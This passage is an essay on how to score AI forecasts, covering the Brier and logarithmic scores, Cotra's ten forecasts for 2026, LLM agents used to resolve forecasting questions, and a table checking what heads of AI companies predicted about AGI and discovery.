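| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

The author expected December 2026 to look roughly like the row for March 2026.

The author considered several arguments that progress would beat the trend. AI might speed up its own development, but the author estimated that even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A breakthrough might help, but the author thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen roughly once a decade. The author had more sympathy for people who distrust time horizons altogether. They point out that AI could barely do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier, so another 18 months might be enough to automate it. But even if that happened by the end of 2026, the author thought powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not, because getting from automated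 software engineering to powerful AI could take one to four years. If events had followed the table through June 2026, the estimate would have risen only to about 15%.

AI progressed faster than the trend on METR's own tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached both of the author's year-end figures by May 2026, seven months early. AI seems less advanced at work inside companies. The author expected it to complete nearly day-long tasks there more often than not by the end of 2026, but OpenAI's agents still failed at most four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October. Halving METR's horizons probably still overstated what AI could do inside companies, at least at OpenAI.

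METR found that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. By the author's conversion, a gain that large would require engineers to work more than ten times faster. Outsiders can't tell whether the conversion is too pessimistic or METR's figure measures something different, but the finding is still a reason to put the chance somewhat above 6%.

### The four clauses in late 2026

On the public evidence, the Nobel clause is not yet true, though it is closest to true in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can verify. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. But the clause requires Nobel-level performance in most disciplines, and the best model's score of 12% on the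 GDPx benchmark is far below that.

The clause on digital interfaces is partly true. Models can process text, images and sound, operate a mouse and keyboard, and browse the internet. If the clause requires only these abilities, it was nearly true when Anthropic wrote it. Under the much stricter standard in Amodei's essay, a model must be more skilled than the most capable people at everything a person can do through these interfaces. METR's follow-up found models far weaker at operating a computer by sight than at software tasks, though that result predates the current models.

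"Hours, days, or even weeks" can refer to how long a task would take a person or to how long the AI keeps working. On the first reading, this clause is also partly true. METR's results support hours and perhaps days for tidy software tasks at a 50% success rate, but not weeks. OpenAI's figures suggest that AI is still unreliable on messier tasks that would take a person a few hours.

The clause on the physical world cannot be checked as written, because Anthropic didn't say how well the system must run the experiment or how much help it may have. A weak version is easy to meet, since a model that can run software can send commands to any laboratory instrument on the same network.

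Anthropic attributed all four properties to the same systems, so the prediction comes true only if the same systems have all four. Redwood's minimum test requires AI to do virtually all AI research. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. People still supervised that work. The share rose fast enough that it would be premature to call the prediction false. As of early December 2026 it remains open, though most of the public evidence is against it.

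### When the choice of measure decides the verdict

Suppose someone predicted that an AI system would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. This benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation consists of interactive environments that people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the same model on the same day, one below the predicted threshold (62.7%) and one above it (99.9%). Each score comes from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can remember. The lower score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and the higher one from a harness that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

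The prediction is false with the standard harness but true with the one that uses OpenAI's features. ARC Prize reasonably compares models by the lower score, because a better harness could otherwise be mistaken for a better model. The higher score may be more relevant to a prediction about what customers will be able to do, since they can use those features too. Either choice is defensible if the checker makes it before seeing the scores.

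A benchmark can also be faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software problems, and automatic tests score the fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that fixed every problem correctly could therefore score only about 84% if those tests rejected its work, and a prediction of a 90% score would fail because of the tests.

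The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise their scores without improving their ability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, note that this problem affects many widely used benchmarks and that scores on leading benchmarks often reach a ceiling within two years. Anyone who predicts a benchmark result several years ahead should therefore also state how to judge the prediction if the benchmark stops being a useful measure.

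Definitions can matter even more than measures. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The researchers' median forecast for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Two people could both quote the survey as the experts' forecast for "AGI" and give dates 69 years apart.

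### What formal resolution criteria look like

Forecasting platforms try to settle these matters before anyone makes a forecast. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had drawn 1,741 forecasters by August 2025, and their median was July 2032. By July 2026 it had moved only to October 2032. The criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, require one system to pass four tests:

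- It passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask it.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on a broad question-and-answer benchmark, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of interview-level problems on a programming benchmark at the first attempt.

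The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, describe its progress while it builds the car. This requirement rules out a combination of four separate specialised programs.

The question can resolve in three ways: a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The developers' statement is the weakest route because it lets a company with a commercial interest settle the question, depending on what counts as "credible". The question is precise, but it doesn't quite measure what most people mean by AGI. The tests are short, so a system could pass all of them and still be unable to do an office job for a week. A system could also meet all four of Anthropic's clauses and fail the tests because it isn't good enough at assembling model cars.

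Criteria can become harder to check over time. An older and easier Metaculus question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires, among other things, that a system score well in mathematics on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. Companies now train models on huge collections of text that they rarely disclose, so outsiders would struggle to check that condition.

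A bet can also fix its terms in advance. In the bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a panel of judges will decide whether AI systems can do at least eight of the pair's ten tasks by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; if not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. The stakes also express confidence as a number instead of a vague verb. On the money alone, Brundage should accept only if he thinks the chance of success is above 91%. The stakes show much less about Marcus's confidence, since he should accept if he thinks the chance is anywhere below that.

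### Can language models do the checking?

Checking statements one by one is slow, and a commenter on jessicata's list proposed having a program collect and grade the predictions of the hundred most prominent AI commentators. The program would first have to recognise predictions. *Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026) describes a set of 3,116 tweets, of which 1,116 contain predictions, and reports an agreement score of 0.75 for detecting them. If a tweet contained several predictions, the labelling rules kept only the most prominent one, a rule that would discard most of Anthropic's four clauses.

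Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to grade the foresight of comments on a technology forum. For about $58, the model processed 930 discussions from December 2015, looked up what had happened since and graded commenters from A+ to F. Karpathy liked the results but didn't measure how often the grades were wrong. The method also skips the fifth step, because nobody defines what would make each comment right before the model looks up the outcome.

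Researchers have measured how often AI agents make mistakes when judging questions that already have clear terms. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and judge the outcomes. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 broke ties. An expert checked 100 of the verdicts and found four errors. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

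In two of the four errors, the system failed to declare a question void, the equivalent of "not checkable". The expert found three such questions in the sample, and the system caught only one. On their own, the Gemini agents would have voided none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. This is a serious weakness for judging commentators, whose statements are often not checkable. The questions were also unusually clear, since the system had kept only about one in nine of its drafts after strict checks for ambiguity. The error rate on loosely worded public remarks is probably higher.

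OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, did worse on questions from the betting site Polymarket. It was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 98.2% for people's answers in a system that settles such bets, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Models especially struggled with the order of events and with questions that took a lot of work to answer, such as counting how often Donald Trump said a phrase at a rally. Having several models debate the answer may lower accuracy.

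Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question, so checking the full set would take about 325 hours. The three Gemini agents disagreed with one another on only 131 questions, which a person could review in about 28 hours. Reviewing only those would miss any question on which all three agents made the same mistake.

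## How is a set of predictions scored?

The simplest way to score a set of predictions is to count how many came true, as Kurzweil did to reach his 86%. This method doesn't account for how hard the predictions were. Suppose Alice makes ten safe predictions, such as that OpenAI will release a new model next year, and gives each a 95% chance. All ten come true. Bob predicts ten surprising events and gives each a 30% chance, and three of them happen. Alice scores 100% and Bob only 30%, even though Bob's estimates matched how often the events happened and people learned much more from his list than from hers.

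The count also doesn't measure confidence. If any probability above 50% counts as a prediction that the event will happen, a commentator gets the same credit for saying 51% as for saying 99%, and so has no incentive to report their actual confidence.

### The Brier score

Meteorologists met this problem early. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote that they had been arguing about how to verify forecasts for more than half a century (Brier, 1950, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*). The score that bears his name is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

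Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p. The expected cost is

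q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so exaggeration and hedging both make the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.16. Saying 95% raises it to about 0.18, and saying 60% raises it to 0.20.

Other reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the gap between p and x, without squaring, someone who believed 80% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% but only 0.20 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward false certainty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if an honest forecast gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if only an honest forecast does. The Brier score is strictly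 proper.

This guarantee applies only to people who want a good expected score. A commentator who wants attention, or a contestant in a tournament that pays only the winner, may gain more from bold claims that are usually wrong.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It charges −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and averages the charges:

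Logarithmic score = −(1/n) × Σ [xᵢ ln(pᵢ) + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, the expected logarithmic penalty changes with p at the rate −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). That rate is zero only when p equals q, where the expected penalty is lowest. A 50% forecast gets a penalty of 0.69 whether or not the event happens. An 80% forecast gets 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't.

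The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. Moving from 99% to 99.9% on an event that doesn't happen raises the Brier penalty only from 0.980 to 0.998, but it raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. At 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and no number of later successes can bring the average back down. That may be fair to someone who entered "100%" on a forecasting site, but the Brier score is usually safer for commentators' public remarks, because a checker often has to guess what probability "will" stands for.

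### Calibration and reference forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. To check this, a scorer groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares each probability with the share of events in that group that happened. Suppose someone gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and six happen. Their Brier score is 0.28. Of this, 0.04 is calibration error, the squared gap between 80% and 60%. The other 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) would remain even if they had said 60% for every event. To reduce it, they would have had to distinguish the six events that happened from the four that didn't.

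Good calibration alone is therefore not much of an achievement. A person who gives every event a 50% chance will look perfectly calibrated on any list where half the events happen, even though their predictions don't distinguish the events that are likely from those that aren't.

Brier scores also depend on the questions. An honest and accurate 95% forecast has an expected cost of about 0.05, while an honest and accurate 80% forecast has one of 0.16. A commentator can improve a raw score just by choosing easier questions. The usual remedy is to compare the score with that of a simple reference forecast on the same questions:

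Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score)

Alice's Brier score of 0.0025 is far better than Bob's 0.21. But suppose an ordinary newspaper reader would have given each of Alice's events a 95% chance and each of Bob's 5%. Alice's forecasts match the reader's, so her skill is zero. The reader would score 0.27 on Bob's events, so Bob's skill is about 23%.

The reference could be a 50% forecast for every question, the historical frequency of similar events, or the continuation of a trend. The best reference is often a group of other people who answered the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey in which 421 people answered the same questions. Most public commentators never answer a shared list of questions, so it is hard to say whether one predicts better than another.

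### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are unusually easy to score because she attached a probability to each of them. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she named two tasks in each of five areas. In each area, she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of being able to do the harder one.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra gave her verdicts as of 13 August. She called a task "falsified" if AI had already done it, even if she had expected AI to do it. The table lists these tasks as "done" instead.

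| Area | Task at about 80% | Verdict | Task at about 20% | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | Not done, but close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
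| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel (a simple story game with choices) | Probably done | Make a story game as good as titles she named | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad result is the most certain, since several AI systems got full marks. The visual novel result is less certain because Cotra suspects that the AI-made games on sale involved more human work than one prompt, though she thinks a good setup could meet her criteria. She had two AI models, Fable and Sol, do much of the research. Fable at first counted the four-minute video as achieved, but when she asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

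Each of the ten forecasts gives AI either an 80% or a 20% chance of doing a task by the deadline, so the score depends only on the number of misses. A miss is a task rated 80% that AI fails to do by the deadline, or a task rated 20% that it does.

| Misses out of ten | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Chance of this many, if her probabilities are right and the outcomes independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
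| 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 9% |
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | |

If she missed two, as her probabilities imply, her Brier score would be 0.16, a skill of 36% over always saying 50%. If she missed four, she would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

If the year had ended on 13 August, the four-minute video would have been a miss, and her score would have depended on the two unclear cases, the party and the paper. She would have scored 0.10 if both went in her favour, 0.16 if one did and 0.22 if neither did. The first is a good score, while the last is barely better than she would get by saying 50% every time. A suitable video by 31 December would lower each score by 0.06, provided that the results for the other tasks stayed the same.

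The party forecast is unclear because current AI seems able to do every part of it, yet nobody has documented a case. Fable thought it had probably happened, Sol thought it probably hadn't, and Cotra leaned towards Sol. The paper forecast is ambiguous because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and software had checked the proofs, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves. In January she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she considered the forecast "beaten in spirit". Both leanings count against her own score, whereas Kurzweil tended to settle doubtful cases in his favour.

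Cotra doesn't appear to have graded the ten predictions again since August, though AI has made progress in mathematics since then. According to the newsletter issue *AI #189*, OpenAI's October release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, at an average of three hours of heavy computing per question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Neither settles the forecast as she wrote it, because a proof with a human partner isn't work "from scratch" and solving a problem isn't the same as writing a publishable paper about it. Cotra said in August that the literal condition might still be unmet at the end of the year because AI agents still wrote so poorly.

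The Brier score also doesn't show whether AI progressed faster or slower than predicted. If the party counts as undone, AI was slower than Cotra expected, and if the paper counts as done, AI was faster, but either result scores 0.64. The number of completed tasks does show this. Her probabilities imply five completed tasks by 31 December (four easier and one harder), and by mid-August AI had completed between three and five. Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

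### What can be learned before a deadline

As of early December, all the forecasts that AI hasn't clearly fulfilled remain open, but the time that has passed already provides some evidence about them. Suppose AI started the year with an 80% chance of doing a task by 31 December, and was equally likely to do it on any day of the year until it succeeded. If AI still hadn't done it by 13 August, the chance would have dropped to about 47%. For a task that started at 20%, the chance would have dropped to about 9%. These figures are probably too low, since AI systems improve during the year and a task may become much easier towards the end of it. Cotra thought the four-minute video was on track.

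Scoring only the settled forecasts before the deadline favors people who expected AI to do a lot. A forecast about whether AI will do a task is settled as soon as AI does it, but otherwise stays open until the deadline. A tally of settled forecasts in August therefore includes only events that happened.

When two people give different probabilities for the same event, the outcome shows which of them to trust more. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI by the end of 2026 a 60% chance, another gave it 5%, and it doesn't arrive by then. The first had given that outcome a 40% chance and the second 95%, so the evidence favours the second by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now put about 70% of their trust in the second.

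That is only modest evidence about 2030. Suppose the same two forecasters had given AGI by 2030 chances of 90% and 40%. Once 2026 has passed without AGI, their forecasts imply chances of 75% and 37% for the remaining years. Someone who had trusted them equally would have started at 65%, the average of their forecasts. That person should now trust the optimist less, because of the miss on 2026, and put the chance at about 48%.

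Real disagreements can be even narrower. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. The outcome will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 if this doesn't happen, and Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 if it does. Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. That prediction can test Erdil, but it can't help decide between the two men's views unless Kokotajlo thinks it much less or much more likely.

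When an event is very unlikely, even reaching the deadline without it provides almost no test of a forecast. In January, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some population of AI systems by the end of 2026. If this doesn't happen, the evidence will favour her forecast over a forecast of 5% by only 1.05 to 1.

Forecasters can also learn from intermediate results. In January, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15. By 5 March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too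 conservative and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December. In May, METR's estimates reached the 16-hour limit of its tasks, so those tasks could no longer show whether her January median was far too low.

If a forecaster revises her January forecast in March, a fair scorer keeps both and judges each from the date she made it. Keeping only the March forecast would hide her earlier error, while keeping only the January one would penalize her for changing her mind. Some forecasting tournaments score the forecast that stands on each day and average those scores over the time the question is open, so an early correction improves the final score more than a late one.

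Intermediate results are weaker evidence when the event itself is several steps away. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a leading company's human researchers to 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts before any deadline had passed, because METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Intermediate results, such as the pace of progress against a scenario's schedule, show whether the early steps came on time. They don't test the forecasters' theory that the later steps will follow from the early ones.

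### Predictions that give only a date

Many commentators give a year and no probability, so neither score applies. The natural measure is the signed error, which is the predicted year minus the actual one. Simon and Newell's chess prediction has an error of 1967 − 1997 = −30 years, and the minus sign means it was too early. The average signed error shows whether someone tends to predict too early or too late, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. Someone who is ten years early once and ten years late once has an average error of zero, so a scorer should also report the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs.

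A year's delay matters more for a forecast made six months ahead than for one made thirty years ahead, so it also helps to compare the actual wait with the predicted one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests that when heads of AI companies said something would happen in six months, assuming six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. Something that took 18 months would be only a year late, but the wait would be three times as long as predicted.

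Predictions of events that haven't happened yet take more care to score. If the predicted date has passed, the error has a minimum but no final value. Vinge's first deadline, March 2023, read as a forecast of superhuman machines, is now at least three and a half years too early, and the error grows every month. A prediction of AGI in 2040 has no error yet, but leaving it out of the average distorts the result. Until AGI arrives, the only AGI predictions that can be settled are those whose dates have passed. Every prediction on a list of settled dates would therefore be too early, even if most of the remaining predictions turn out to be too late.

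Giving probabilities for several dates avoids much of this. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This forecast gets its first Brier score at the end of 2027, while a forecast of only "2034" would go untested for years. Moving a date later also isn't always an admission of error. If 2027 ends without AGI and nothing else changes, the median moves from 2034 to about 2039 because all the remaining probability is on later years.

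### Small sets of related predictions

Ten forecasts are too few to judge anyone. If Cotra's probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes were independent, she would still have a 12% chance of four or more misses, which would give her a worse score than someone who always said 50%. If all ten tasks were coin tosses, she would have a 17% chance of three or fewer misses, which would make her look skilled. Her score typically varies by chance by about 0.08 in either direction, which is half the expected score. Reducing that variation to 0.02 would take about 144 independent forecasts.

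Calibration is even harder to check, because it requires dividing the set into smaller groups. If the right probability for each of the five easier tasks is 80%, AI has a 74% chance of doing at least four of them. If the right probability is only 60%, the chance is still 34%.

Forecasts about AI are also far from independent, since the same few models attempt all the tasks. Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten AI achievements an 80% chance, and all ten failed because progress stalled for a single reason. The forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.64 despite having made only one mistake. If the outcomes had an average correlation of 0.3, ten forecasts would let us estimate the average success rate no more precisely than about three independent ones.

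Cotra's design protects her from part of this. A film good enough for a festival would normally meet the conditions for the four-minute video too, so she would normally miss on at most one of them. If the other pairs work in roughly the same way, she would get the five harder tasks wrong in a year of very fast progress and the five easier ones wrong in a year of no progress. Her worst score would be 0.34 in either case. She later thought the two video tasks were too close in difficulty, which makes the pair less useful for telling fast progress from slow.

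When predictions are related, the result can depend on how they are averaged. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, their first comparison of their scenario with events, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) averaged by category and put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because categories with many predictions counted for more. They preferred the lower figures from averaging by category.

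## What did heads of AI companies predict about AGI and discovery, and what happened?

Most of the dates company heads have given for AGI are still in the future. Of the forecasts that outsiders can already judge, Elon Musk's for 2025 was wrong, while several about AI making discoveries were right or too cautious. The table gives verdicts as of early December 2026. Most of the wording from 2025 comes from jessicata's list, which gives no exact dates.

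| Speaker | Said | Wording in brief | Deadline | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | False |
| Musk | 2025 | Superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open, but almost certain to fail |
| Musk | August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of next year | End of 2027 | Open |
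| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
| Altman | June 2025 | 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | True |
| Altman | June 2025 | 2027 "may" bring robots that can "do tasks in the real world" | End of 2027 | Not checkable |
| OpenAI | 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026 | End of 2026 | True, and too cautious |
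| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | 2025 | AGI "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI by 2029 or 2030 (as reported) | 2030 | Open |
| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind) | 2025 | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 | Open |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | 2025 | AI that acts over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of next year | End of 2026 | Not checkable |
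| Eric Schmidt (formerly Google) | 2025 | AI-based "world-class mathematicians" likely within a year | During 2026 | True for proving theorems |

### Musk's deadlines

In April 2024, Musk thought the computing power dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every nine months, so he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. That didn't happen. In 2025 he said superintelligence might come that year and would otherwise come the next year "for sure". Mint's *Elon Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence by end of 2026* (2026) reports that he gave the same deadline at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. On 31 August he moved the deadline to the end of 2027. Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026) reports that by late September he was saying AI could outperform people in every field by the end of 2027 or 2028.

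Musk's deadline moved back 24 months in the 28 months between April 2024 and the end of August 2026. He first put the event 20 months away, and when he last gave a single date, it was 16 months away. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that this is essentially the same prediction with a new date. That isn't quite fair, because the wording changed too. The August version leaves out physical work but requires AI to beat people at every digital task, which is arguably harder than being smarter overall than any one person.

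Musk predicted that AI would beat every person at everything by 31 December 2026. That deadline hasn't passed yet, but his August post suggests that he has given up on it, since he now allows another year for digital tasks alone.

His wording became more confident after his forecasts began to fail. If "probably" meant 70% in 2024, that missed forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, where 1 is the worst possible. "For sure" can hardly mean less than 99%, so a miss at the end of December would score at least 0.98.

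Musk has also pushed back a longer-range forecast. In April 2024 he thought AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in five years, which gives 2029. In June 2026 he said it would take four or five years, which gives 2030 or 2031 (Ratnam, 2026, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity*).

His earlier statements don't all fit the pattern. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In May 2022 he wrote that he would be surprised if there was no AGI by 2029. His predicted date moved about four years later, then back to 2025, and has kept getting later since. Only the 2022 forecast has a deadline far enough away to have a serious chance of coming true.

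Marcus attributes the pattern to Musk's interest in his companies' share prices. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and says Musk didn't answer. Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believes, since he has little reason to care about a million dollars.

### Legg, Hassabis and Altman

Legg's estimated date for human-level AI has hardly changed in 15 years. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his estimate unchanged, with a mean of 2028. In 2025 he said this forecast now meant a 50% chance within three years, or by 2028.

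Hassabis's estimate of three to five years from 2025 pointed to AGI between 2028 and 2030. In May 2026 he told Axios that he expected it by 2029 or 2030, according to NDTV, so only the early end of his range changed, moving a year later. He has also described DeepMind, which he founded in 2010 with Legg and Suleyman, as a twenty-year project.

The steadiness of Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts is only weak evidence of good judgement. They chose dates far enough away that neither has had to explain a miss, whereas Musk keeps choosing dates no more than two years away. Forecasters may keep a date because events have matched their expectations, or because they have stopped paying attention to events. Legg's 50% forecast will also be hard to discredit, because it gets the same score whether or not AGI arrives by 2028.

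The two also differ from Musk in what they predict. Hassabis's benchmark for AGI is the ability to invent scientific hypotheses, not just prove existing ones. His examples are coming up with a conjecture as significant as the Riemann hypothesis, or with relativity from the information Einstein had.

Altman's predicted dates have moved earlier. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which would mean 2030 to 2032 if "a few" is two to three. In 2025 he expected AGI by the end of the US presidential term in January 2029. NDTV reports that at a summit in India in February 2026, he said superintelligence could arrive as early as 2028. Anthropic's predicted date for "powerful AI" is earlier still, in late 2026 or early 2027.

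Altman has described his past views inconsistently. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". In an interview published in September 2026, which Marcus quotes, he said that a year earlier he had not thought "we would be on a short-term trajectory to superintelligence". He may have meant different things by "close" and "short-term". But if readers can't tell from his 2025 essay whether he expected superintelligence soon, they can't use it to judge his foresight.

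Neither Altman nor OpenAI has a 2026 deadline for AGI. In July, Polymarket traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year at 11%, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Singularity*. Such an announcement would be OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

Suleyman's forecast about how long AI can work can't be tested as stated, because nobody can observe an infinitely long time horizon. A testable version might be that AI would reliably finish months-long projects without help by the end of 2026. The public evidence is against that. The best-documented long effort by a group of AI agents lasted 88 hours, and OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

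### "The Gentle Singularity" as a set of dated claims

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman used less certain wording for each successive year from 2025 to 2027. He wrote that 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work, 2026 "will likely see" systems that work out novel insights, and 2027 "may see" robots that do tasks in the real world.

Altman published the essay in June 2025, and in his first claim he described something he thought had already happened, so only the second is a prediction with a deadline.

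The third prediction cannot fail, because "may" allows for any outcome. It is also too easy to fulfill, since industrial robots have done tasks in the real world for decades. Altman presumably meant general-purpose robots. A stricter prediction would be that businesses will use humanoid robots about as productive as people by the end of 2027. That looks unlikely. Marcus quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says that no humanoid robot now in use is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

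In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi called these predictions bold, with the caveat that this depends on the "may" and on what the key terms mean. The claims about later years are looser. Altman wrote that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways but probably will be in other very important ways, and almost any decade would fit one of those two descriptions. For 2035, he suggests that "maybe" people will solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next.

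Altman expects one person to be able to get strikingly more done in 2030 than in 2020. This claim could be tested if someone chose a measure, such as output per hour in a particular occupation, and decided how large a gain counts as striking, since Altman specified neither.

### What AI achieved in mathematics in 2026

The predictions about discovery are easier to test than the AGI dates because mathematical results can be checked unusually well. Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but contest problems have known answers, so the stronger evidence comes from previously unsolved problems.

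According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a language model first resolved a somewhat famous problem in May 2026. The problem was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Much larger claims followed in the autumn.

| Claim | Announced | What outsiders have checked | What remains unconfirmed |
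| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with an outside force | 8 September, OpenAI | Mathematicians who have looked at it believe the proof is correct | Journal review and the dispute over credit |
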